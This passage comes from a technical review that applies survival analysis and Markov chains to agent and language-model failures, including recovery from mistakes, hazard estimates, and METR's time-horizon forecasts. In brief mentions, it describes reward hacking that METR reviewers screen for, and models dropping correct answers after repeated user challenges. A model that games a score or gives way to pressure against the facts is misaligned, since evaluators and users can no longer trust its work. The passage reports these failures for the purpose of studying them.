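in which severity reinforces itself only weakly when it is low. For $\alpha$ below $4\beta$, severity always returns to zero. At $\alpha = 5\beta$ it returns to zero from anywhere below 0.28 but climbs to 0.72 from anywhere above. Noise can then carry a run over the unstable point, as in Kramers' valley, which could produce the kind of abrupt failure that some experiments report. Carson fits neither this drift nor the original one to data.

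### How exit time grows with distance

The models also differ in how much longer an agent lasts when the acceptable region is wider. The table gives mean exit times for $\sigma = 1$, with error growth, drift and correction each at a rate of 0.1. There are boundaries at the stated distance on both sides of the start, except in the drift row, which has only one, in the direction of the drift. The random walk needs both boundaries because its mean time to reach a single one is infinite.

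| Model | Distance 5 | Distance 10 | Distance 20 | Growth with distance $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that amplify themselves | 13 | 21 | 28 | logarithmic, $\ln a$ |
| Steady drift | 50 | 100 | 200 | linear, $a$ |
| Pure noise | 25 | 100 | 400 | quadratic, $a^2$ |
| Correction | 72 | 65,000 | $3\times10^{17}$ | exponential, about $e^{\gamma a^2/\sigma^2}$ |

When errors amplify themselves, doubling the distance to the boundary adds only about seven time units, the time an error takes to double. With self-correction, doubling the distance from 5 to 10 makes the run last about 900 times longer. Researchers who have logged a deviation score at every step can make this comparison on existing runs by moving the boundary and recalculating the first passage times. If enough runs reach the wider boundaries, this comparison distinguishes the four models more clearly than the shape of one survival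 curve does.

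## Markov chains fitted to recorded runs

Most agent logs contain no deviation score, but they record what the agent was doing at each step, such as planning, calling a tool or retrying after an error. A researcher can sort the steps into a handful of labelled states and treat each run as a sequence of states that ends in success or failure. If the sequence has the Markov property, the run is a Markov chain with two absorbing states. Let $\tau_\oplus$ be the step at which a run reaches success and $\tau_\ominus$ the step at which it reaches failure. A run cannot leave an absorbing state, so it reaches only one of the two, and the time for the other is infinite. Both are first passage times, and the run fails if $\tau_\ominus < \tau_\oplus$.

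The matrix $Q$ holds the probabilities of moving between the working states, with a row for the current state and a column for the next. The exit vectors $r_\oplus$ and $r_\ominus$ hold each state's probability of ending the run at the next step in success or in failure. Each row of $Q$ and its two exits add up to 1. The matrix

$$N = (I-Q)^{-1} = I + Q + Q^2 + \cdots$$

gives the expected number of steps spent in each working state before the run ends. A run that starts in state $i$ succeeds at exactly step $t+1$ with probability $(Q^t r_\oplus)_i$, because it moves among the working states for $t$ steps and then exits. Adding up the first $d$ of these terms gives the probability of success within $d$ steps:

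$$R(d) = \left[(I + Q + \cdots + Q^{d-1})\,r_\oplus\right]_i = \left[(I-Q^d)\,N\,r_\oplus\right]_i.$$

As $d$ grows, $Q^d$ shrinks to zero, so the probability of ever succeeding is $R_\infty = [N r_\oplus]_i$.

### A worked chain

Suppose an agent is either on track or off track, and ignore success for now. At each step, an on-track agent slips off track with probability 0.02. An off-track agent recovers with probability 0.3, fails with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays off track. Then

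$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.98 & 0.02\\ 0.30 & 0.60\end{pmatrix}, \qquad N = \begin{pmatrix} 200 & 10\\ 150 & 10\end{pmatrix}.$$

A run that starts on track takes an average of 210 steps to fail, with 200 spent on track and 10 off track. The agent takes 50 steps on average to slip and then spends an average of 2.5 steps off track before it either recovers or fails, with a one in four chance of failure. It therefore slips four times on average before failing, and $4 \times 52.5 = 210$. Without recovery, the first slip always leads to failure, so the mean time to failure is 60 steps, with 50 before the slip and 10 after it.

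The hazard is zero at the first step, because the agent has to slip before it can fail. It rises to 0.48% within about ten steps and stays there, with about 4.8% of surviving runs off track at any time. The hazard normally levels off like this in a chain with a few states and fixed probabilities.

If an on-track agent can also finish the task with probability 0.01 per step, its chance of staying on track is 0.97 per step. The agent then spends an expected 66.7 steps on track and 3.3 off track. Multiplying each time by the per-step probability that the run ends from that state gives a 2/3 chance of success and a 1/3 chance of failure. Without recovery, the chance of success is only 1/3. With recovery, 34% of runs succeed within 50 steps, 51% within 100 and 63% within 200.

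A researcher can also use the chain to estimate the value of a local improvement. Suppose a new tool raises the chance of recovery from 0.30 to 0.35. The agent spends 3.3 steps off track, and at each one its chance of returning to the track is now 0.05 higher. Returning raises its chance of success from 1/2 to 2/3. The estimated gain is $3.3 \times 0.05 \times 1/6$, or 2.8 percentage points, and the exact gain is 2.6 points.

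### TraceToChain

*Measuring the Unmeasurable*, a paper from April 2026, presents a program called TraceToChain that builds such a chain from logs. Earlier systems, such as *ProbGuard* (2025), learned chains from agent runs to estimate the risk of reaching an unsafe state. TraceToChain adds tests of whether a chain fits the runs.

The program turns each step into a list of numbers. These can come from simple facts, such as the type of tool, the error code and whether the step is a retry, or from a model that encodes the agent's written reasoning. Ward clustering then groups similar steps, and each final group becomes a state in the Markov chain. The clustering starts with every step in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger adds least to the spread within groups. The program keeps the number of groups with the best silhouette score, which compares each step's distance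 to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group.

To estimate the transition probabilities, the program counts how often one state follows another and adds one to every count:

$$\hat Q_{ij} = \frac{c_{ij}+1}{c_i+m+2}.$$

Here $c_{ij}$ is the number of moves from state $i$ to state $j$, $c_i$ is the number of all moves and exits from $i$, and $m$ is the number of working states. Exit probabilities are estimated the same way. The extra count avoids probabilities of zero, but it overestimates the probabilities of rare events. In a chain with five working states, a state with 100 recorded moves and no failures gets a failure probability of 1/107, or 0.9% per step. Over a run of several hundred steps, a type of failure that never appeared in the logs could dominate the forecast.

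The program then applies two tests. The order test checks whether the last two states predict the next one better than the last state alone, using the Akaike information criterion, a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. With five working states, a first-order chain has 30 free probabilities and a second-order chain has about 150, so the second-order chain scores better only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 120. With few logs, the test will therefore tend to favour the first-order chain even if it is wrong.

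The fit test compares predicted and observed success times among successful runs but does not check failure times, which is a serious gap in a model of failure. The chain also places each failure at the last step of the run, because the log records the outcome there, but Wang and colleagues found that a run can go wrong long before that step.

TraceToChain also reports how uncertain its estimates are. In the paper's examples, a typical 95% interval for a transition probability is about 0.11 wide. If the chance of failing while off track in the worked chain is known only to be between 0.05 and 0.15, the mean time to failure could be anywhere from 157 to 370 steps.

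### Three scores from one distribution

Agent tests often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, or pass^k, the probability that all $k$ succeed. If the attempts are independent and follow the same chain, both follow from $R_\infty$:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-R_\infty)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = R_\infty^k.$$

The worked chain has an $R_\infty$ of 2/3, so three attempts give a pass@3 of 96% and a pass^3 of 30%. The third score is the reliability decay curve, which *Measuring the Unmeasurable* equates with $R(d)$, so all three scores can be computed from the distribution of a single time, $\tau_\oplus$.

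However, pass@k and pass^k depend only on the level at which $R(d)$ flattens out, so two agents with the same eventual success rate have identical scores even if one fails early and the other late. The decay curve $R(d)$ does contain timing, but it can only rise as the step budget grows, because a larger budget cannot undo a success. *Beyond pass@1*, which introduced the name "decay curve", plots success against task length instead, so its curve usually falls. A chain fitted to runs of one task gives the curve for step budget. Deriving the curve for task length from that chain requires a further assumption about how longer tasks differ.

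The formulas also fail if attempts share something that affects success, such as the difficulty of the task. Suppose an agent always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds a third of the time on the rest. Its average is still 2/3, but pass^3 is 52% instead of 30%, and pass@3 is 85% instead of 96%. The paper proves that shared conditions always raise pass^k and lower pass@k, so a pass^k higher than the formula predicts can be a sign of differences between tasks.

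### Tests of the fitted chains

The main validation uses seven sets of synthetic runs named after agent frameworks such as ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT. For each set, the researchers generated 400 runs from a known absorbing chain, added noise and cut about 5% of them short. They fitted a chain to half the runs and compared its predicted success curve with the observed curve for the other half. Over 50 steps, the largest gap between the curves in any set was 0.053. Chance can easily produce a gap of that size with 200 test runs, so the fitted chains predicted the curves about as well as the data allowed.

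The synthetic runs were Markov chains, so this experiment cannot show whether real agents' runs are too. The paper leaves raw runs from SWE-bench (software repair) and τ-bench for later, because analyzing them first requires stable definitions of what to record at each step.

The choice of states may also matter more than these results suggest. In one of the paper's tables, which uses a 6-state chain, success accounts for at least 54% of the exits from every Reflexion state, so the chain must eventually succeed at least 54% of the time. In another table, which uses a 12-state chain, Reflexion's eventual success rate is 7%.

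*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) tests the Markov assumption on real output, though from reasoning models rather than agents. One test checks whether squaring the one-step transition matrix gives the two-step matrix, as it should for a Markov chain. In the worked chain, this means an agent that is on track now should be on track two steps later with probability $0.98^2 + 0.02 \times 0.3$, or 96.6%. The states fitted this rule better than shuffled sequences did, but this is weak evidence because shuffled sequences also obey the rule, apart from sampling noise. A direct comparison of first-order and second-order chains is more informative, and it favoured the first-order chain in most runs. However, the method that extracted the states already assumed a first-order chain, which may have biased the comparison towards that result.

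### A chain without recovery

Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), models chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model generates intermediate steps before its answer, as a Markov chain. Each state is either correct or in error, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest chance of moving from a correct state to an error state. Guo treats the final answer as correct only if all $n$ steps are correct, so the constant-risk formula, $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$, is an upper limit on the chance of error. This limit can be far too high for an agent that recovers from errors. In the worked chain without a success exit, 41% of runs have failed or are off track after 100 steps, while the formula with $\varepsilon = 0.02$ gives a limit of 87%.

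The formula matched Guo's synthetic tasks to within 5%, but those tasks consisted of separate steps with a preset error rate, so a close match was almost guaranteed. The thesis reports that the constants can be off by a factor of two or three on natural tasks.

A second model in the thesis conflicts with the first. It assumes that reasoning steps amplify earlier errors, which limits accuracy at depth $\delta$ to at most about $e^{-c(\delta-d^*)^2}$ beyond a critical depth $d^*$, where $c$ depends on model size. If accuracy followed this curve, the hazard would rise in proportion to $\delta-d^*$, whereas the hazard in a chain with fixed transition probabilities levels off.

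Guo measured the depth limit $d^*$ on addition, logical proofs and grid navigation, using twelve language models with at most 13 billion parameters, and found values between 19 and 30. However, the thesis defines depth as the number of reasoning steps times the number of model layers. A 32-layer model would then exceed a limit of 27 at its first step, so the measurements must use another unit, apparently steps of the task. They therefore do not confirm the derivation, and results from models this small are little guide to where current agents fail.

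### Is a first mistake absorbing?

Agents sometimes recover from a first mistake and solve the task, so a first mistake is not an absorbing failure state. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 runs from September 2026 or earlier. These were 1,851 computer-use tasks in a terminal, 565 software repairs and 102 analyses of biological data. Human annotators looked for the first decision that was wrong on the evidence available at the time and led away from a solution. They found such a decision in 1,122 of the runs, and in 69.5% of those the agent did not solve the task.

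Another 588 runs failed without any single decisive mistake. The paper's counts and percentages let us compare the failure rates of runs with and without a first mistake.

| Runs | Failed after a first mistake | Failed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 28% | about 23% |
| Computer use | 81% | about 48% |
| All runs | 69.5% | 42% |

In software repair, a first mistake hardly changed the outcome. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference between domains to feedback, since a failing test exposes a bug and a passing test confirms the repair. Terminal tasks offer less feedback of this kind. Agents usually noticed their mistakes on terminal tasks, but within each domain, agents that noticed a mistake recovered about as often as agents that did not.

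The overall figure of 69.5% depends on the mix of tasks, because about three quarters of the first mistakes came from terminal runs. Weighting the two main domains equally would lower it to about 55%. The definition of a mistake also excludes harmless slips, which makes mistakes look harder to recover from than slips in general. The paper describes its findings on recovery and on domains as "directional".

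The step labels also give transition probabilities. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software repair and 5.3% in computer use. After a wrong step, the figures were 40.4% and 58.1%. Wrong steps therefore came in streaks of about two, but 81% of the terminal runs with a mistake still failed. In about 84% of failed runs in the two domains, the last step was correct in itself. An agent can take a sensible step while leaving an earlier mistake unrepaired. A useful chain therefore needs a state for unrepaired mistakes, which the labels "correct" and "wrong" do not provide.

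Some of the clustering comes from differences between runs. Terminal runs with at least one wrong step averaged 7.5 wrong steps, more than a fifth of their steps. A step that follows a wrong one is more likely to be wrong because it belongs to one of these runs, even if one mistake does not cause another.

Other studies measure recovery differently. In *GTAGym* (2026), agents playing a video game recovered from 179 of 565 first errors (31.7%) within ten decisions. *ReflectPO* (2026) used a language model as a judge and found that Qwen3-8B, a small model, later corrected 18.7% of its wrong steps. Recovery looks more common when only successful runs are counted. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), 39% to 44% of the successes on 36 tasks came after the agent hit an error and repaired it. None of these results fits a model in which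 the first error always ends the run.

### Visible and silent mistakes

Recovery seems to depend on whether the environment shows the agent that something is wrong. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a simulated survival world, most agents eventually recovered from explicit error messages, although one received 468 rejections for invalid building sites before seven of its commands succeeded. They did worse when no message prompted them to act. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) studied computer tasks of more than 60 steps and found that high-level mistakes showed no visible sign for a median of 17 steps. In 60% of cases, the mistake became visible only at the final step. Without hints, agents noticed between 20% and 38% of the mistakes, depending on the model.

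Wang and colleagues found that 72% of their failed runs contained evidence against the error before the failure, and that no agent acted on it in 88% of those runs. They studied only failures, so these figures leave out runs in which an agent used such evidence and succeeded.

Suppose half of all slips in the worked chain are silent and the agent never repairs them, while the other half keep the original recovery rate. The mean time to failure, again without a success exit, falls from 210 steps to 90. If the agent then recovered from every visible slip, the mean would rise only to about 113 steps. Making the silent slips visible would bring it back to 210, even if the agent got no better at repairing slips.

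## Failure rates measured step by step

When researchers score every step of a run as right or wrong, they can estimate the hazard directly, without first choosing the states of a chain. They can't do this from success rates on tasks of different lengths, as Zhao points out, because those rates mix changes in hazard during a task with differences between tasks. Step scores at least show when each failure happened, although pooling unlike tasks can still distort the estimate.

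### Hazard from a table of runs

Suppose ten runs have a limit of five steps. Five fail, and the other five stop before failing, for reasons unrelated to how well they were going.

| Run | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last step | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ending | failed | failed | stopped | failed | stopped | failed | stopped | failed | stopped | stopped |

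The hazard at each step is the number of runs that failed at that step divided by the number that attempted it. These hazards determine the Kaplan–Meier survival curve.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs attempting it | 10 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Failures | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hazard | 10% | 11% | 14% | 20% | 33% |
| Survival | 90% | 80% | 69% | 55% | 37% |

One run fails at every step, yet the estimated hazard more than triples because fewer runs are left. The late estimates are also the least certain. Greenwood's formula, which *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) applies to agents tempted by an early reward, gives the variance of the survival estimate. With $d_i$ failures among $n_i$ runs at step $i$,

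$$\text{Var}\,\hat S(t) \approx \hat S(t)^2\sum_{i\le t}\frac{d_i}{n_i(n_i-d_i)}.$$

The 95% interval for survival at step 5 runs from about 0 to 73%, and nearly two thirds of the variance comes from that last step.

Discrete-time hazard regression estimates how a factor, such as the wording of a prompt, changes the hazard. Each run becomes one row per attempted step, marked 1 if the run failed there and 0 if it did not. The ten runs give 34 rows, five of them marked 1. A logistic regression then fits

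$$\ln\frac{h_t}{1-h_t} = \alpha_t + \beta x.$$

Every step has its own baseline $\alpha_t$, so the regression makes no assumption about how the hazard changes from step to step. A one-unit increase in the factor $x$ multiplies the odds of failure by $e^\beta$, the odds ratio. An odds ratio of 2 raises a hazard of 5% to 9.5%.

In an accelerated failure time model, a factor stretches or shrinks the time to failure instead:

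$$\ln\tau = \mu + \theta x + s\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random and $s$ sets its size. Changing $x$ from 0 to 1 multiplies all failure times by $c = e^\theta$. If $c$ is 0.5, a median of 40 steps becomes 20. The distribution of $\varepsilon$ determines the shape of the hazard, and one common choice gives the Weibull curve:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}, \qquad h(t) = \frac{k}{\lambda}\left(\frac{t}{\lambda}\right)^{k-1}.$$

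Here $\lambda$ sets the time scale and $k = 1/s$ is the shape parameter, which is unrelated to the $k$ in pass^k, the number of runs. The hazard falls over time if $k$ is below 1, stays constant if $k$ is 1, and rises if $k$ is above 1. Halving all failure times doubles a Weibull hazard when $k = 1$ and quadruples it when $k = 2$.

### A running sum with the plan supplied

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can carry out a long plan they are given. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total. In the main tests, they ran seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, 100 times each.

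All but the two smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. Even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns, which implies an average hazard of at least 4.5% per turn. Accuracy per turn also declined as the runs went on. This measure counts a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Like Mittal's accuracy per step, it includes runs that have already failed, so its decline is not evidence that the hazard rises.

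To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Models with over 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, stayed almost perfect. But adding errors to the history lowered their accuracy too, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Wang and colleagues consider this experiment the closest thing to an intervention among the studies linking past errors to later ones. In most of the other studies, a hard task could cause both the earlier and the later errors.

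Self-conditioning cannot affect the hazard of a first error, so the test with an error-free history comes closest to measuring it. Judging by that test, the hazard rises for the smaller models but may be constant for the larger ones over 100 turns.

Past errors matter if it takes more than one error to reach the failure boundary. Suppose a run fails at its third error, and the risk of an error is 1% per turn before the first error and 10% afterwards. The mean time to failure is then $100 + 10 + 10 = 120$ turns, compared with 300 if the risk stays at 1%. A random walk with independent steps cannot produce this rise in risk. Errors that amplify themselves could produce it, as could a Markov chain in which an agent that is off track is more likely to make another error.

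When the Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 was stable however many errors the history contained. Asking the Gemma3 models to reason step by step did not remove the effect of earlier errors. Deleting older turns from the input helped ordinary models, but this task suits deletion unusually well because a model needs only the latest total to continue.

A separate test gave models many words in a single turn and checked only the final total. With at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120. If the risk of error per addition were constant, GPT-5's would be about 1 in 10,000, but a single check at the end cannot show whether it was.

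### Later tests of rising risk

Several 2026 studies examine the same questions on other tasks, some with newer models. *Contextual Drag* (2026) gave 11 reasoning models failed attempts at problems in mathematics, science, coding and puzzles. The models' new solutions stayed close to the faulty ones, even when a label marked the old attempt as wrong. Frontier models also lost accuracy, though less than small open-weight ones. Sinha and colleagues had removed earlier reasoning from the history and kept only the answers, which may explain why they found no such effect in reasoning models.

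*Pigeonholing* (2026) compares how often models solve a spatial problem from a clean start and after two wrong answers of their own. The rank correlation between the two success rates was 0.13 for GPT-4.1, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4.1's success rate on a problem from a clean start therefore barely predicted its success rate after two wrong answers. These correlations do not measure how far accuracy fell.

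In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) measured the hazard of three kinds of error separately. Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, processed a ledger of 400 records. It had to count the records, copy the code in each, add two numbers, and flag any code it had seen before. It never lost count in 20 runs. The hazard of an error in copying the code or adding the numbers stayed between 0.4% and 0.5% per step. The hazard of missing a duplicate or falsely flagging one rose from 0.19% per step in the first 200 steps to 1.1% afterwards.

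Even among runs with no earlier error of any kind, the hazard of a duplicate error rose from 0.1% to 1.3%, so self-conditioning is not needed to explain the rise, though the later figure is based on only five errors. The hazard seems to have risen mainly because the steps got harder. A duplicate from 150 or 300 steps back can appear only late in a run, and new codes are easier to confuse with old ones when there are more old ones. For duplicates 5 or 40 steps back, the miss rate did not rise, as the model missed 7 of 120 early in the run and 4 of 100 late. The hazard can therefore rise without the model deteriorating.

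Serval also added 10 to one of the model's counts. In all 20 runs the model continued from the wrong number, so the deviation persisted as it would in a random walk. When the true count was restated before every message, the model returned to it within two steps, so the restoring force here came entirely from outside the model.

Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model, compute a checksum through 196 dependent tool calls. Of the 34 runs that produced a checksum, 21 were correct, which corresponds to a constant failure risk of about 0.25% per call. Another 71 runs produced no checksum. If these count as failures, the success rate falls to 20% and the risk rises to about 0.8% per call.

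Nearly half of those 71 runs stopped within the first 24 calls, which implies a hazard of roughly 1.7% per call at the start and 0.7% later. But the logs mix different setups, including aborted development runs, and the model collapsed early when the software dropped its previous reasoning from the input. The hazard may fall only because the data combine bad setups with good ones. Some later failures happened at a fixed place in the calculation, and seven long runs skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47 of 64. Neither the falling hazard nor the failures at a fixed place fit an equal risk at every call.

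In a conference paper, Guo and two colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's risk of failure per move rises, rather than staying constant, on puzzles about rearranging a list. The model solved 78% of puzzles that needed 10 moves and 34% of those that needed 30. If the risk were constant, the 10-move result would predict 47% for the 30-move puzzles. The fitted hazard starts at 2% per move and doubles by move 20. However, this estimate comes from comparing puzzles that need different numbers of moves, and puzzles that need more moves also require a harder search for the solution.

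### Conversations under pressure

*Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) applies survival analysis to conversations in which a user challenges a correct answer up to eight times. The challenges include "Are you sure?", claims of expertise and suggestions of a wrong answer. A conversation fails when the model first gives an incorrect answer. The data cover 36,951 turns, 700 questions and nine models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1.

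For each turn, the researchers measured how much the user's message differed in meaning from the previous one. A large change multiplied GPT-4o's hazard by about 4.7 in a Cox model, which allows the baseline hazard to have any shape. In an accelerated failure time model, it multiplied GPT-4o's time to failure by about 0.15. But a larger total change since the start of the conversation appeared to lengthen the time to failure, by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6.

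Survivorship is a simpler explanation than Li and colleagues' suggestion that models adapt to gradual change. Their accelerated failure time model uses one summary per conversation, so longer conversations have larger total changes because they contain more messages. If every message differs from the last by 0.5, the total is 1.0 at turn 3 and 3.5 at turn 8. The Cox model compares conversations at the same turn, but those that have survived large changes probably involve easier questions. Elsewhere the paper reports the opposite pattern, in which the quarter of conversations with the largest totals failed after a median of 4.2 turns. The user's messages also come from eight fixed templates, so an "abrupt" change is a switch between kinds of challenge rather than a change of topic.

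The Weibull model correctly ordered about 87% of comparable pairs of conversations by failure time, but the paper does not give the model's shape $k$. The test results allow a rough estimate. Of 140 conversations, 52 survived all eight turns and 88 failed, at turn 5.7 on average. A constant hazard of 11.6% per turn would leave the same share surviving, but the average failure would come at turn 3.9. Matching the observed average requires a $k$ of about 2.5. This is evidence against constant risk and is consistent with a random walk that starts well inside the boundary, although the later challenges may also have been harder to resist. The sample is another weakness, because the paper does not explain why it is so small. The full dataset must contain over 4,000 conversations, and the researchers set aside a fifth of them for testing, which is far more than 140.

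Li and colleagues also argue that accelerated failure time models predict better than Cox models late in a conversation. At turn 8, the average squared error was 0.446 for the simpler Cox model, 0.027 for the Weibull model and 0.000 for a third model. An error of zero is implausible, because it would require certain and correct predictions for every conversation. The calculation may have mishandled the conversations that never failed.

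The Weibull model can also give early warnings. At each turn, the chance of failing within the next two turns is

$$1-\frac{S(t+2)}{S(t)},$$

and the monitor raises an alert when this passes a threshold. It raised one before the failure in 76% of the failing conversations, a median of two turns ahead, and in 19% of the others. In this sample, an alert therefore raised the probability of failure from 63% to 87%. The researchers calculated this afterwards from recorded conversations and did not use the alerts to intervene.

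### Waiting for a second marshmallow

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* adapts a psychological test in which children could have one marshmallow immediately or two if they waited. At each of 20 steps, an agent either claims one marshmallow, which ends the run, or waits. The researchers tested eight models, including Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek 3.1, across 84,540 runs. They varied the agent's persona, whether it saw other agents' choices, and whether it had to question itself before deciding.

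Agents claimed the marshmallow at the first step in 6.2% of runs and by the final step in 17.6%. The hazard therefore averaged about 0.7% per step over the 19 steps after the first. A constant hazard would have to be about 1% per step to produce the same final survival, so the pooled data rule out a constant hazard.

Much of the fall in the hazard seems to come from differences between conditions. In the hazard regression, playing a child rather than an adult had an odds ratio of 8.65, enough to raise a hazard of 1% to 8%. Agents with risky personas claim early, so the agents that remain are more patient. When the researchers removed the personas, the early spike shrank and the hazard became flatter. Seeing other agents' choices made almost no difference (odds ratio 0.99), and compulsory self-questioning slightly increased the risk.

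GPT-4o-mini's hazard was nearly flat, which fits constant risk, but 15 claims in roughly 10,600 runs are too few to test the shape. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made a claim in about 43% of its runs, mostly near the start, so its hazard peaked early. An early peak fits a random walk that begins close to the boundary, but a mixture of patient and impatient personas fits it equally well.

The failure rates of Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small peaked a second time in the last six steps. The failure rate of a random walk with constant drift has only one peak, and that of a small Markov chain normally levels off, so neither explains the second peak. The agent's prompt includes how many of the 20 minutes have passed, and the late peak may be a response to that information.

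It is also debatable whether claiming the marshmallow is a failure. The rules let an agent take it at any time, and an agent told to act as a child who craves marshmallows may be following its instructions.

### Errors outside the transcript

None of the three main studies gave models the tools of a working agent. In the running sum and the conversations, an error exists only in the text, so editing the text removes it. A working agent's errors also change files and databases. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this case with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They stopped other agents at 319 points where each had saved a wrong value, then had the two models continue from each point with the same state but different versions of the history.

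The models got 66% of the remaining values right when given a truthful note about the error, compared with 51% when given an uninformative note. Rewriting the history as if the agent had saved the correct value lowered their accuracy from 50% to 44%. Removing errors from the history helped in the running sum, but here it hid a problem that the agent still had to fix.

False reports of success were similarly harmful in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday applications. When a database change had not taken effect, agents completed 28% of tasks if a message falsely confirmed the change, compared with 45% if the message reported the failure.

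Such confirmations can also mislead researchers who score steps by whether the tool call succeeded. In the first of these two environments, agents declared 1,074 of the original runs finished, but in 393 of those, the environment still held a wrong value that a tool had confirmed saving. Researchers using this method would have counted those errors as correct steps.

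## Success against task length, and forecasts for longer tasks

Forecasts about long tasks mostly use records of whether an agent completed each task, without scores for individual steps. Researchers plot success against the time each task takes a human, then extend the curve to longer tasks. METR's time horizon curve is the best-known example.

### How METR builds its curve

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks. For most of them, the human time is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. Nguyen and Fithian put the typical number of attempts at about four per task. For 29% of the tasks, too few people succeeded or the timings were unusable, so METR used an expert's figure instead.

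An agent then makes six runs at each task. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an agent earns the score without doing the intended work, and rescore them where necessary. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's results. If $p$ is the probability of success on a task that takes humans time $t$,

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t.$$

Each doubling of $t$ lowers the log-odds of success by $\beta$. The 50% horizon is the time at which the right-hand side is zero, so $T_{50} = 2^{\alpha/\beta}$. The same curve can be written as

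$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/T_{50})^s}, \qquad s = \frac{\beta}{\ln 2},$$

which statisticians call log-logistic. With a slope $s$ of 0.8, doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of success by $2^{-0.8}$, or 0.57. An agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours would then succeed on 36% of 20-hour tasks and 25% of 40-hour tasks.

The fit treats all runs as independent, but six runs of the same task have far more similar results than the curve implies. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if runs were independent, all runs by the same agent on the same task would have the same result in about 60% of cases, but the actual figure is 83%. Repeating a task therefore adds little information, and the accuracy of the curve depends mainly on the number of different tasks.

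### Current horizons and their uncertainty

The choice of tasks affects the results. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days. The new suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR has human timings for only five of them.

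Estimates became less certain as agents approached the top of this range. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. When an agent solves nearly every task, there are few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%.

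METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November, with tasks that take people much longer. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a work week, and that the length of task frontier models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, a 40-hour horizon would grow to about 400 hours in a year, compared with about 130 hours at the older pace of one doubling every seven months.

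Cotra's forecasts show how much the assumed rate of progress matters. In January 2026, the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra guessed 24 hours to allow for faster recent progress, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. The November figure is already close to 40 hours, although the comparison is inexact because the task suite changed.

Human completion times in the new suite are mostly estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined how errors in human times affect METR's results. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR's averages leave out, would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that scales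 all the times equally does not affect growth. But the doubling time could change if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

Some of the new tasks also require judgment that software cannot score. In one, models designed AI evaluations for METR's research, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations good enough to use. The best result, by Claude Opus 5.5, was "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model had been "clearly below the bar". There are few such tasks, so they provide little basis for predicting how fast models will improve at them.

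### A gentler slope than constant risk

METR calculates its 50% and 80% horizons from the same fitted curve, so their ratio depends only on the slope:

$$\frac{T_{80}}{T_{50}} = 4^{-1/s}.$$

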